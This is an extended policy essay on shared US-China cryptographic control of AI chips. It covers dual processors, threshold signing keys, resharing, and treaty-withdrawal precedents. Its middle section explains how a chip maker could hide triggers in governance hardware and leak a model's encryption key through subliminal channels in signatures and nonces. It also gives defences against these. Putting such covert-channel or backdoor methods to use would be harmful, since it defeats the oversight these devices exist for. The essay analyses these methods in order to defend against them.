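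Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

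Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

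The Shenzhen meeting produced one new understanding on AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's account was vaguer. It called for keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems (Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They announced no agreement on chip exports.

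The two governments then scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January.

Neither government has publicly put keys on an agenda. Chips have been on the agenda, but only as goods that China wants to buy and the United States restricts. Trump's opening remarks at Shenzhen and China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, although observers were watching for them. Trump did tell Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

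Neither president has asked for a slowdown that shared keys could enforce. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed any globalist regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi wants AI under human control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

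### Two processors that must agree

Even if politics allowed the United States and China to share custody, engineers would have to build a device that neither country could use against the other. The obvious candidate is the pair of guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest, one from each bloc. They think this design suits a world with two blocs because countries outside both could trust the device unless the blocs colluded.

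Suppose a laboratory asks a chip to join a training run:

1. Both processors receive the same description of the run.
2. Each adds the run's computation to the total so far and compares the result with the signed limit.
3. Each sends "allow" or "refuse" to a comparison circuit.
4. The circuit lets the run start only if both have sent "allow". If the answers differ, the device locks.

A secret instruction to ignore the limit would therefore have no effect if only one processor contained it, but one processor would be enough for a secret instruction to refuse. Either bloc could hide a trigger that made its own processor refuse on command, shutting down the other's data centres without signing anything. If the circuit needed only one processor's "allow", a shutdown would require both processors, but each state could lift the limit on its own chips.

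The owner could reduce the danger by filtering everything that reaches the device, to block triggers sent from outside. But a date, or a pattern in the owner's own data, could still act as a trigger.

Accidental errors would also lock devices. If each processor gave one wrong answer every ten years, about 55 devices would lock each day in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which has 200,000 processors. The designers would have to let a device repeat the calculation before locking, and decide how many repeats to permit.

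### Nested and exchanged enclosures

The comparison circuit would sit inside two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosures to be the hardest part to agree on, because engineers can check a processor's logical design mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

Two layers of enclosure, one built by each bloc, give less protection than they appear to. A state that wants to open the chips on its soil knows how its own layer works and may have kept a secret way through it, so only the other bloc's layer protects the chips from that state. Two layers also make the device harder to cool and repair, and each has a circuit that can wipe the chip by mistake.

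Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips. American engineers would make the enclosures for chips in China, and Chinese engineers those for chips in the United States, so both would try to build one that the user could not open. Aarne and Petrie think keeping the builder away from the finished chips would address many concerns about backdoors. They rule out the same exchange for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

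But an enclosure can restrict chips too, since it erases their secrets when it detects an intruder. If an American enclosure contained a hidden radio receiver, Washington could trigger a false alarm whenever it chose. Chinese engineers could open samples to look for a receiver, but Beijing would again have to trust an American company about the enclosures they didn't open. Exchanging enclosures therefore fails because of the same suspicion that stopped the H20.

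### Two keys or three

The simplest rule is 2 of 2, which lets either government freeze every governed chip once an update expires. Allowing one government to extend the old rules alone would end that threat but make secret extensions possible.

With a third key holder and a 2-of-3 rule, one refusal would no longer freeze the chips. But either state could then govern the other's chips by winning over the third party. A better arrangement would require both states to sign any change to the rules, but let any two of the three key holders extend the existing ones.

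| Rule | New rule against one state's wishes | Chips stop when one state refuses | What a state gains by controlling the third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Impossible | Yes | There is no third party |
| 2 of 3 | Possible if the third party agrees | No | It can sign anything alone |
| Both for changes, any two for extensions | Impossible | Only if the third party refuses too | It can keep old rules running |

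The last rule is the least bad, but its weakness is serious if the old rules turn out to be unsafe, because the worried state could not tighten them or let them lapse as long as its rival and the third party kept extending them.

It is hard to name a third party that both would accept. Chinese officials want the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump objects to globalist regulation and would probably reject a UN body. Singapore and Brazil trade with both powers, but the November rule made their supply of advanced American chips depend on licences from Washington. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. An international secretariat like the IAEA's, with staff from both countries, would be the most credible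 choice, but its members would need to agree on how to appoint its head before anyone gave it a key.

### Counting nations instead of signatures

American cryptographers began studying how to share control with a rival country long before AI chips existed. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on equipment for verifying arms treaties with the Soviet Union. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, presented in 1988, he considered an action that should require consent from representatives of both nations.

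An ordinary threshold cannot guarantee this because anyone's share counts toward it, whichever country they work for. Suppose four Americans and four Soviets hold shares under a 4-of-8 rule. The four Americans can act alone. Raising the threshold to five prevents that, but four Americans can still act with one bribed Soviet. Simmons solved this by dividing the secret between the nations first, then dividing each nation's part among its own people. The scheme might require two Americans and two Soviets, and extra Americans could not substitute for a missing Soviet.

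In the earlier signing example, the private key was 3, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 11. To share that key, Washington picks 5 and Beijing picks 9, which add up to 14 and leave 3. Washington splits its 5 among four officers so that any two can use it, and Beijing does the same with its 9. As in FROST, the officers can use their parts to help produce a signature without anyone assembling the key. Neither government needs to know how the other chooses its officers.

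This protects each state against a few of its own officials. It also makes the key a 2-of-2 key between governments, so it freezes when either one refuses.

### A message hidden in a signature

Simmons also discovered that digital signatures can carry secret messages. As he recounted in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), the discovery came from a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos contained them. Each report from the field would carry a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge.

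Many signature schemes let the signer choose a random number, so one message has many valid signatures. A device can pick one whose digits encode hidden information. The first methods could hide only a bit or two, but ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 missile silos apart. A Soviet planner who knew which silos were full could have aimed at those first.

AI chips would have the same problem with attestation. Suppose a Chinese laboratory encrypts its best model with a 256-bit key, and its American-made chips send a signed report of their firmware to Washington every hour. The maker has secretly designed the chip to disguise the next eight bits of the model's key and try random numbers until the signature ends in the disguised bits. That takes about 256 attempts, which a chip can finish almost instantly. Washington has the whole key after 32 reports, or 32 hours. Chinese engineers who inspect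 the reports see valid signatures with random-looking endings.

The laboratory can protect itself by supplying part of the random number. The chip first commits to its part, the laboratory's equipment then adds another, and the laboratory forwards the signature only if the chip used both. The chip cannot steer the result because it committed before it saw the second part. Some cryptocurrency wallets already work this way. One common form of RSA allows only one valid signature for each message, so the chip has no choice to exploit, but a quantum computer could break RSA.

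Licence requests could leak secrets more easily, because the nonces in Petrie's off-switch are supposed to be random and a chip could hide data in them. Two 128-bit nonces could hold the model's entire key. If the laboratory combined its chips' nonces into a hash tree and added a random number of its own, the foreign signer would see a single hash that no chip had controlled. But the signer could not then tell how many chips it was licensing or where they were.

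### Equipment that Americans, Russians and inspectors could all trust

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent years on a similar problem. In September 1996 they began the Trilateral Initiative, under which the IAEA would verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. The host state had to be sure that the inspection equipment revealed no secrets, and the inspectors needed to know that the host had not tampered with it.

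Their answer was an information barrier. A detector and a simple computer inside a shielded enclosure checked a few agreed properties, such as whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether there was more than a set amount. Inspectors saw only a green or red light for each property. Each light could reveal only one bit, which left very little room for a hidden message. Inspectors could check for rigging by testing the equipment on materials that were not secret and taking apart copies chosen at random.

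American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000. The initiative ended in 2002 with a draft agreement that no state put into effect. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov later built its own version with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, thirteen years after the work began. Neither country has used such equipment for routine inspections of its weapons material.

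The engineering succeeded, but under much easier conditions than chips present. The computer in the box did one short calculation and never needed new software, whereas a guarantee processor has to keep up with an AI chip's data and accept updates for years. The American and Russian governments were on fairly good terms in the late 1990s, but that was not enough to get the equipment into use.

Later researchers went further in avoiding complex electronics. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton, described a detector for warhead inspections built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The chip's designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for inspections decades later. It also has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for engineers to compare with the published design under a microscope. The comparison circuit between two guarantee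 processors could be almost as simple, and it is the only component that both blocs would have to trust completely.

### The best case for and against

Shared keys would be the most direct remedy for Beijing's complaint about the H20, that Americans could change the chip alone, because any change would also need a Chinese signature. The United States would get a limit that also applied to Huawei. Both governments have said they fear losing control of AI systems and seeing cyber and biological weapons spread to people outside government. Neither would have to trust the other, since the US-Russian equipment was designed for parties who each assumed the other would cheat.

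Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She warns that when trust is low, a technical failure can look like a deliberate attack, and she considers the obstacles to cooperation more political than technical. She wants the two countries to manage shared risks while they continue to compete, but she does not propose shared keys.

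Other Chinese scholars expect little from the summits. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said Shenzhen would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China, and advised against "excessive illusions". A Tsinghua scholar cited in *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred cooperation in narrow areas where the two countries' interests overlap. Shared control of every advanced chip would be a very sweeping framework.

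The two countries' recent conduct is a stronger argument against shared custody. Washington restricts chips and Beijing restricts minerals such as gallium and germanium, and each suspends or revives its restrictions depending on how talks are going. A quarterly signature would give both of them something new to withhold. The trade truce ends on 10 January, so an update due on 31 December would become part of the trade talks even if neither side disputed its content. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department announced its November rule three days before the presidents met.

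The United States also has little incentive to share control while its officials believe they are years ahead, and neither side can yet prove that its chips contain no hidden trigger. The case against shared custody is currently much stronger than the case for it. It would weaken if Chinese chips caught up, or if an accident alarmed both governments more than their rivalry does.

### Smaller steps

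The two governments could first use keys together in the incident channel. Each would give the other a public key and sign its warnings, so that a forged alert could not start a crisis. No chip would be involved. Xiao suggests beginning with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and those officials could hold the keys. Washington has already asked for a channel that works quickly, and Beijing would give up nothing.

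The dialogue participants' interest in testing methods could lead to a joint signature. If experts from both countries agreed on a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, both governments could sign the file, and a laboratory could show that it had used the agreed version. If one state refused to sign, the document would be delayed, but no computers would stop. Officials would also practice tasks that a key ceremony requires, such as confirming each other's key fingerprints and dealing with a late signature.

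As a next step, each side could publish a design for a guarantee processor and send a hundred samples to a laboratory in a third country, where the other side's engineers would try to break them. Xiao recommends third countries for technical meetings because Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet directly. American export rules would make it difficult to hand over confidential designs, but they generally do not cover published ones. Beijing could examine American security hardware before any of it entered a Chinese data centre, and Washington would learn whether Chinese factories could produce a device that matched its published design.

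Both governments might then let such devices report on one civilian data centre in each country. The devices could not block work there, and the operators could disconnect them. This trial would test for hidden channels and false alarms, and show how much both security services would tolerate. A failure at this scale would do limited harm, and neither state would have to reveal a military site.

A 2-of-2 key, which requires both countries' approval, would come last and cover only training runs far larger than any under way, so neither side would have a quarterly expiry to exploit. The United States would accept a limit on work it had not yet begun, and China would get its first formal say over American AI development.

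## Removing a party that leaves the agreement

The United States or China might want to leave a shared-key agreement, as might any member of a larger one. The departing state would still have its key or key share, copies of updates that the parties had signed but not released, and chips that need the others' signatures to keep running. Treaty law determines when that state's duties end, but the parties would have to settle everything else themselves.

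### The law of leaving a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a treaty without an exit clause generally allows no exit unless the parties meant to allow one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

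Article 62 provides narrow grounds for withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a change might be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Without an exit clause, the parties could argue for months over whether such a change had occurred.

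Arms-control treaties usually have an exit clause. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's.

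For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke reasons that members might need to leave to stay ahead of a state that had not joined, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks for twelve months because the leaver has to give up its chips in that time.

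Finke assumes that the parties cannot stop one another's chips. If they can, a long notice period is dangerous for the party leaving, because during a year's notice its chips would need four quarterly updates signed by states it had just offended. A government that expected to lose its chips in the third month would rather give no notice. A chip treaty that requires a year's notice therefore has to guarantee that the other parties will keep signing updates for the departing party's chips throughout that year.

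Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a leaver from further duties once its exit takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A promise to erase a key share the following month could lapse before the leaver had to keep it. An exit clause should therefore include these terms:

- The leaver destroys its key material and backups before witnesses, at least a month before its exit takes effect.
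- It has no vote on rules that start after its exit, but it keeps signing extensions until then.
- The parties list every update they have signed but not released, and the next update makes chips reject any they no longer want.
- The duty to keep other parties' secrets and firmware flaws confidential continues after the exit.
- Chips in the leaver's territory follow an agreed wind-down.

The parties also need to plan for several departures at once. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. But if three members of a 5-of-7 group leave and stop signing, the other four are one short of the five needed to sign anything, even though their treaty is still in force.

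### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In December 2002 it cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, where the agency was monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It then expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, saying that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained.

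The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. The NPT's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate, while the notes to the draft AI treaty treat North Korea as having left. A chip agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that a suspended notice is void and that a new one starts a full notice period.

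Because of the IAEA's equipment, governments knew within days what was happening at Yongbyon. They had almost four years to respond before North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, but failed to prevent it. A state that broke the seals on its own governance key could sign a message the same day, so the other parties would need a way to remove its key without relying on it to give notice.

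### Iran's withdrawal from inspections

A state can also stop cooperating without leaving. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove 27 cameras that Iran had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It left in place about 40 others that came under its basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. At three of the sites, IAEA inspectors took the cameras down and stored them there, with their recordings, under the agency's seals. The IAEA (2022) warned that even if Iran returned to the deal, the agency could not be fully confident that Iran had declared every centrifuge made since February 2021.

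Some cameras were reinstalled after a later agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, but they could not show what had happened while they were down. A similar gap at a signing site would be worse, because the host could have copied its key share in that time. The parties would have to reshare the key before they trusted that site again.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law also barred inspectors and the installation of cameras, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran IAEA set terms for conditional cooperation*. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the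 NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recounts. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on a plan for inspections, which Iran ended in November.

By mid-November 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November Iranian MPs debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security commission said bills to leave the treaty were ready and awaited a decision by the state (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

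Over those 16 months, a chip agreement would have needed five quarterly updates, so it would need a rule for members that neither cooperate nor leave. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties end the treaty between themselves and a state that has seriously breached it if they all agree, and the offender has no vote. A chip agreement could treat a member as leaving if it missed two signings in a row or kept inspectors away from a signing device for 30 days.

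A party should not be removed automatically when inspectors are absent from its territory. IAEA inspectors left Iran because of the bombing, and under an automatic rule, attackers who were also key holders could have caused Iran's removal by driving the inspectors out. An independent panel should confirm the facts, and absences that follow an armed attack should not count.

### Removing a key from a signature list

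Suppose blocs A, B and C must all sign every update, and C stops taking part. A and B want the chips to accept a new list without C's public key. If this change also needs all three signatures, C can veto its own removal.

If A and B can make the change without C, C's veto over other rules is worth little. The parties have several options:

| What removes C | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Signatures from A, B and C | C can stay and block every update |
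| Signatures from A and B | A and B can expel C to get their way |
| A removal that C signed earlier, plus signatures from A, B and the panel | The panel may be biased |
| No signature from C reaches the chip for six months | Chip owners in A and B can withhold C's signatures from their own chips |

The pre-signed removal is probably the best of these. At each quarterly ceremony, every approver would sign an update that removes only itself and is valid for six months. The others could use it only if the panel confirmed that the approver had given notice or stopped taking part. An approver that secretly planned to leave might refuse to sign the next update, but the previous one would stay valid for another three months, and the refusal would be a warning.

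Removing a party could also freeze the existing rules for six months. A and B would then gain little by expelling C over a disagreement, but they could not tighten the rules in an emergency.

Owners in C's territory would refuse to install the update removing C, so their chips would keep the old list of approvers. C could not update those chips alone, since they would still require A's and B's signatures. But if the parties had let any single approver extend the current rules, C could keep its chips running under those rules indefinitely. This is a strong reason to require at least two signatures for an extension.

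Removal is simpler under a 5-of-7 list, because five of the remaining six members can sign the new list. On chips that have not yet installed it, the departing member would need four other members' signatures to authorize anything.

### Resharing a threshold key

When the members share one private key, a departure need not change anything on the chips, because the public key depends on the private key and not on how the members divide it. The remaining members can therefore reshare the private key even if the factory has fused the public key into the silicon.

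*Pivot* (2026), a paper about servers that jointly use one secret key for a different purpose, includes a procedure for passing such a key to a new group without assembling it. The same method works for signing keys. In the earlier example, the private key was 3, the public key was 8, and parties 1, 2 and 3 had the shares 5, 7 and 9, any two of which could sign. Suppose that party 3 leaves and party 4 joins. Calculations with shares again keep only the remainder after division by 11:

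1. Parties 1 and 2 turn their shares into pieces that add up to the key. For this pair, the multipliers are 2 and 10. Party 1 gets 2 × 5 = 10, and party 2 gets 10 × 7 = 70, which leaves 4. The pieces add up to 14, which leaves 3.
2. Each party picks a new random line that starts at its piece. Party 1 picks 10 + 3*x* and party 2 picks 4 + 6*x*.
3. Each privately sends every member of the new group the height of its line at that member's number.
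4. Each member adds up the heights it has received, including any from its own line. The total is its new share.

| Line | Height for party 1 | Height for party 2 | Height for party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1: 10 + 3*x* | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Party 2: 4 + 6*x* | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Total (new share) | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Any two of the new shares still produce the key. For parties 1 and 4, the multipliers are 5 and 7, and 5 × 1 + 7 × 6 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 3, the key. Party 3's old share does not work with the new ones. Combining it with party 4's new share gives 4 × 9 + 8 × 6 = 84, which leaves a remainder of 7 instead of 3.

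The group can change its size and threshold at the same time. In *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), the new members also add their own random polynomial, which makes their shares independent of the old group's.

A dishonest party 1 could start its line at the wrong number, which would give everyone shares of a different key. *Pivot* prevents this by making each old holder prove that it computed the start of its line from its genuine share. In the example, party 1's old share is 5, and the share's public counterpart is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. The line should start at twice the share, so the public counterpart of the starting number should be 9² = 81, which leaves 12. Party 1 must publish 12, which matches the correct starting number of 10 because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves 12.

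The new group should then make a test signature and check it against the public key on the chips before anyone erases an old share. If the members erased the old shares first and the new ones proved faulty, nobody could ever sign for those chips again.

Resharing also lets holders secretly expel other members. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any five holders can reshare the key among themselves and leave out the other two, and the chips would not detect the change. In *Pivot*, the new group signs a certificate of its public values. Publishing these certificates would show everyone who belonged to the official group, but conspirators would not publish theirs.

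If every holder must sign, every holder must also take part in resharing, so a departing party can veto its own removal here too. If an off-switch's circuit contains only a 2-of-2 key, one state's departure would end all licences permanently. The parties must either accept that risk or build in a spare public key, but whoever controlled the spare could govern the chips alone, and neither state would have a real veto.

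### Erasing the old shares

The old shares still work after resharing because they belong to the same private key. In a 5-of-7 scheme, any five old shares can produce a signature that every chip accepts, so the parties are safe only if at least three of the seven holders erase theirs. If the departing party keeps its share, at least three of the six remaining parties must erase theirs.

In general, *n* − *k* + 1 holders must erase their old shares. That is also the number needed to block an update, because a holder that erases its share can never again sign with it. A rule that is easy to block is therefore also easier to clean up after a departure:

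| Rule | Remaining holders who must erase if one leaver keeps its share | Chance of failure if each remaining holder has a 10% chance of keeping a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 5.2% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.13% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 0.002% |

The last column assumes that the copies survive by independent accidents, such as forgotten backups, and that the leaver obtains all of them. If two of the six remaining holders in the 5-of-7 scheme deliberately kept their old shares for the leaver, it would need copies from only two of the other four, and the chance of failure would rise to 5.2%.

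Nobody can prove that every copy of a share is gone. An HSM can sign a statement that it has deleted a share, and witnesses can watch a machine crush the device, but a copy may exist elsewhere. The parties can reduce this risk by creating each share inside its device and numbering every backup, so they can destroy the backups with the original.

Regular resharing would also help. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) credits this defence against slow theft of shares to Herzberg and colleagues. If states reshared every quarter, they would have erased earlier sets of shares before anyone announced an exit, and only the latest set would be in dispute.

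Old shares remain dangerous for as long as any chip accepts the matching public key. If the chips' public key can be replaced, the remaining parties should first reshare the current key, so that signing can continue without the leaver. They can then generate a new key and install its public half with the next update. The blocks in Petrie's off-switch cannot change keys, so security would depend on the old shares staying erased for the life of the chip.

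### Britain's exit from Euratom

Britain's departure from Euratom was orderly but slow. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and remained under Euratom's safeguards until 31 December 2020, 45 months later. Chips updated quarterly would receive 15 updates in that time.

In June 2018 Britain signed new safeguards agreements with the IAEA to replace the ones that included Euratom. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation built up a national inspection system to take over Euratom's work. Under Article 84 of the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain became British property, and Britain paid for it at its value in the Union's accounts.

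A party that leaves could buy its signing devices in the same way, but only after the other parties had watched it erase the secrets on them. The same condition would apply to cameras at signing sites, since anyone who extracted a camera's private key could forge its footage.

Euratom could be relaxed about its equipment because Britain already had nuclear weapons and was not leaving to escape inspection, and because both sides wanted nuclear trade to continue. A state that left a chip agreement to train a forbidden model would have much less reason to be patient.

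### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

Chips in the territory of a party that leaves resemble the warheads that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil, but Moscow controlled the means of launching them. In Minsk, on 30 December 1991, the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons in agreement with the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. This gave Ukraine a legal veto, but no lock on the weapons made a launch depend on its consent.

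This arrangement worried both sides. Ukraine depended on Russian specialists to maintain the warheads, and Russia had to consider that Ukraine's missile engineers, whose factory had built some of the missiles, might eventually replace the controls. A state with good chip engineers and many locked chips would pose the same risk, because it could work on the locks for years without inspectors present.

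In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the warheads would go to Russia for dismantling. Over the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in June 1996, and Russia broke its promise in 2014.

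Ukraine received the reactor fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but the promise to respect its borders had to hold after they were gone. A state giving up chips would have good reason to ask for compensation in stages instead of assurances.

Ukraine's process took four and a half years from Minsk to the last shipment, which would be too slow for chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development between 2.7 and 3.9 years after a newer one comes out. If negotiations took as long as Ukraine's, most of the chips would be obsolete before the talks ended, so delay would favour the states that had stayed.

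### Expiring rules as leverage

Once C has left, A and B can stop signing for its chips. The chips then stop working within three months if they need quarterly updates, or within days if they have an off-switch that needs frequent licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties could spread chip production across countries so that no bloc could make chips alone, which would stop a party that leaves from replacing the chips it lost.

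The same power may keep states from joining or lead them to cheat. Finke argues that members want a plausible way out and are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A government that expected a shutdown could stockpile ungoverned chips or look for a flaw in the lock before giving notice. The draft AI treaty addresses stockpiling by letting its executive council limit annual chip production, but it has no comparable provision against a secret search for flaws.

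A shutdown would also hurt the states that stayed, because their companies may own data centres in C or buy services from them. C would have a strong reason to break the locks, because the chips would still be valuable. The draft treaty's notes give a mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At that price, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would contain chips worth about $3.1 billion.

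The draft treaty requires a party that leaves to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disable them permanently, under supervision. The withdrawal article does not mention payment. If a former member pursues AI that the treaty forbids, the remaining members may sabotage its facilities or attack them as a last resort.

Iran's case suggests that such threats can make a supervised exit harder. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, so the threats cannot fully explain the restrictions.

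The notes to the draft also mention stronger measures. Each side could install kill switches in the other's clusters, but that would give both a reason to strike first in a crisis. They could instead keep the most important chips in third countries, which could confiscate them if a party left. That would avoid stranded chips, but few major powers would put their best data centres under another government's control.

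### A twelve-month wind-down

A negotiated wind-down would give C enough security to announce its exit openly. Suppose that C gives twelve months' notice and that any two of the three blocs can extend the current rules:

| Month | Keys | Chips in C's territory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C gives notice and loses its vote on later rules. | A and B sign twelve one-month extensions and give them to a neutral holder. |
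| 1–3 | A and B remove C's key from the list. C destroys its signing device before witnesses. | The holder releases one extension a month, as long as inspectors can count the chips. |
| 4–9 | The parties make chips reject any unreleased updates they no longer want. | C sells the chips in its largest clusters back in batches, and receives payment for each batch when it leaves. |
| 10–12 | A and B prepare the final update for the remaining chips. | The remaining chips switch to a permanent baseline of permitted uses, such as running existing AI models. |
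| After 12 | C has no part in signing. | Missing chips receive no more extensions and stop. |

The neutral holder could not change any rules, because it would have only finished extensions and no key. If it gave them all to C at once, C could run its chips under the old rules for at most a year. If it refused to release them, A and B could sign replacements directly.

C would no longer fear that its hospitals and banks could lose their AI services overnight, and A and B would get a count of the chips before inspectors left. The permanent baseline is the main risk for A and B, because they could not force C to repair a flaw in it. They should therefore leave C only as many chips as they could tolerate being unlocked, which is too few to train a frontier model.

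C could also change its mind and revoke its notice at any time before month 12, but by then its key would be gone, so A and B would have to sign an update adding a new one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A returning member could make the same offer, and A and B could delay restoring its vote until those inspections had found nothing wrong.
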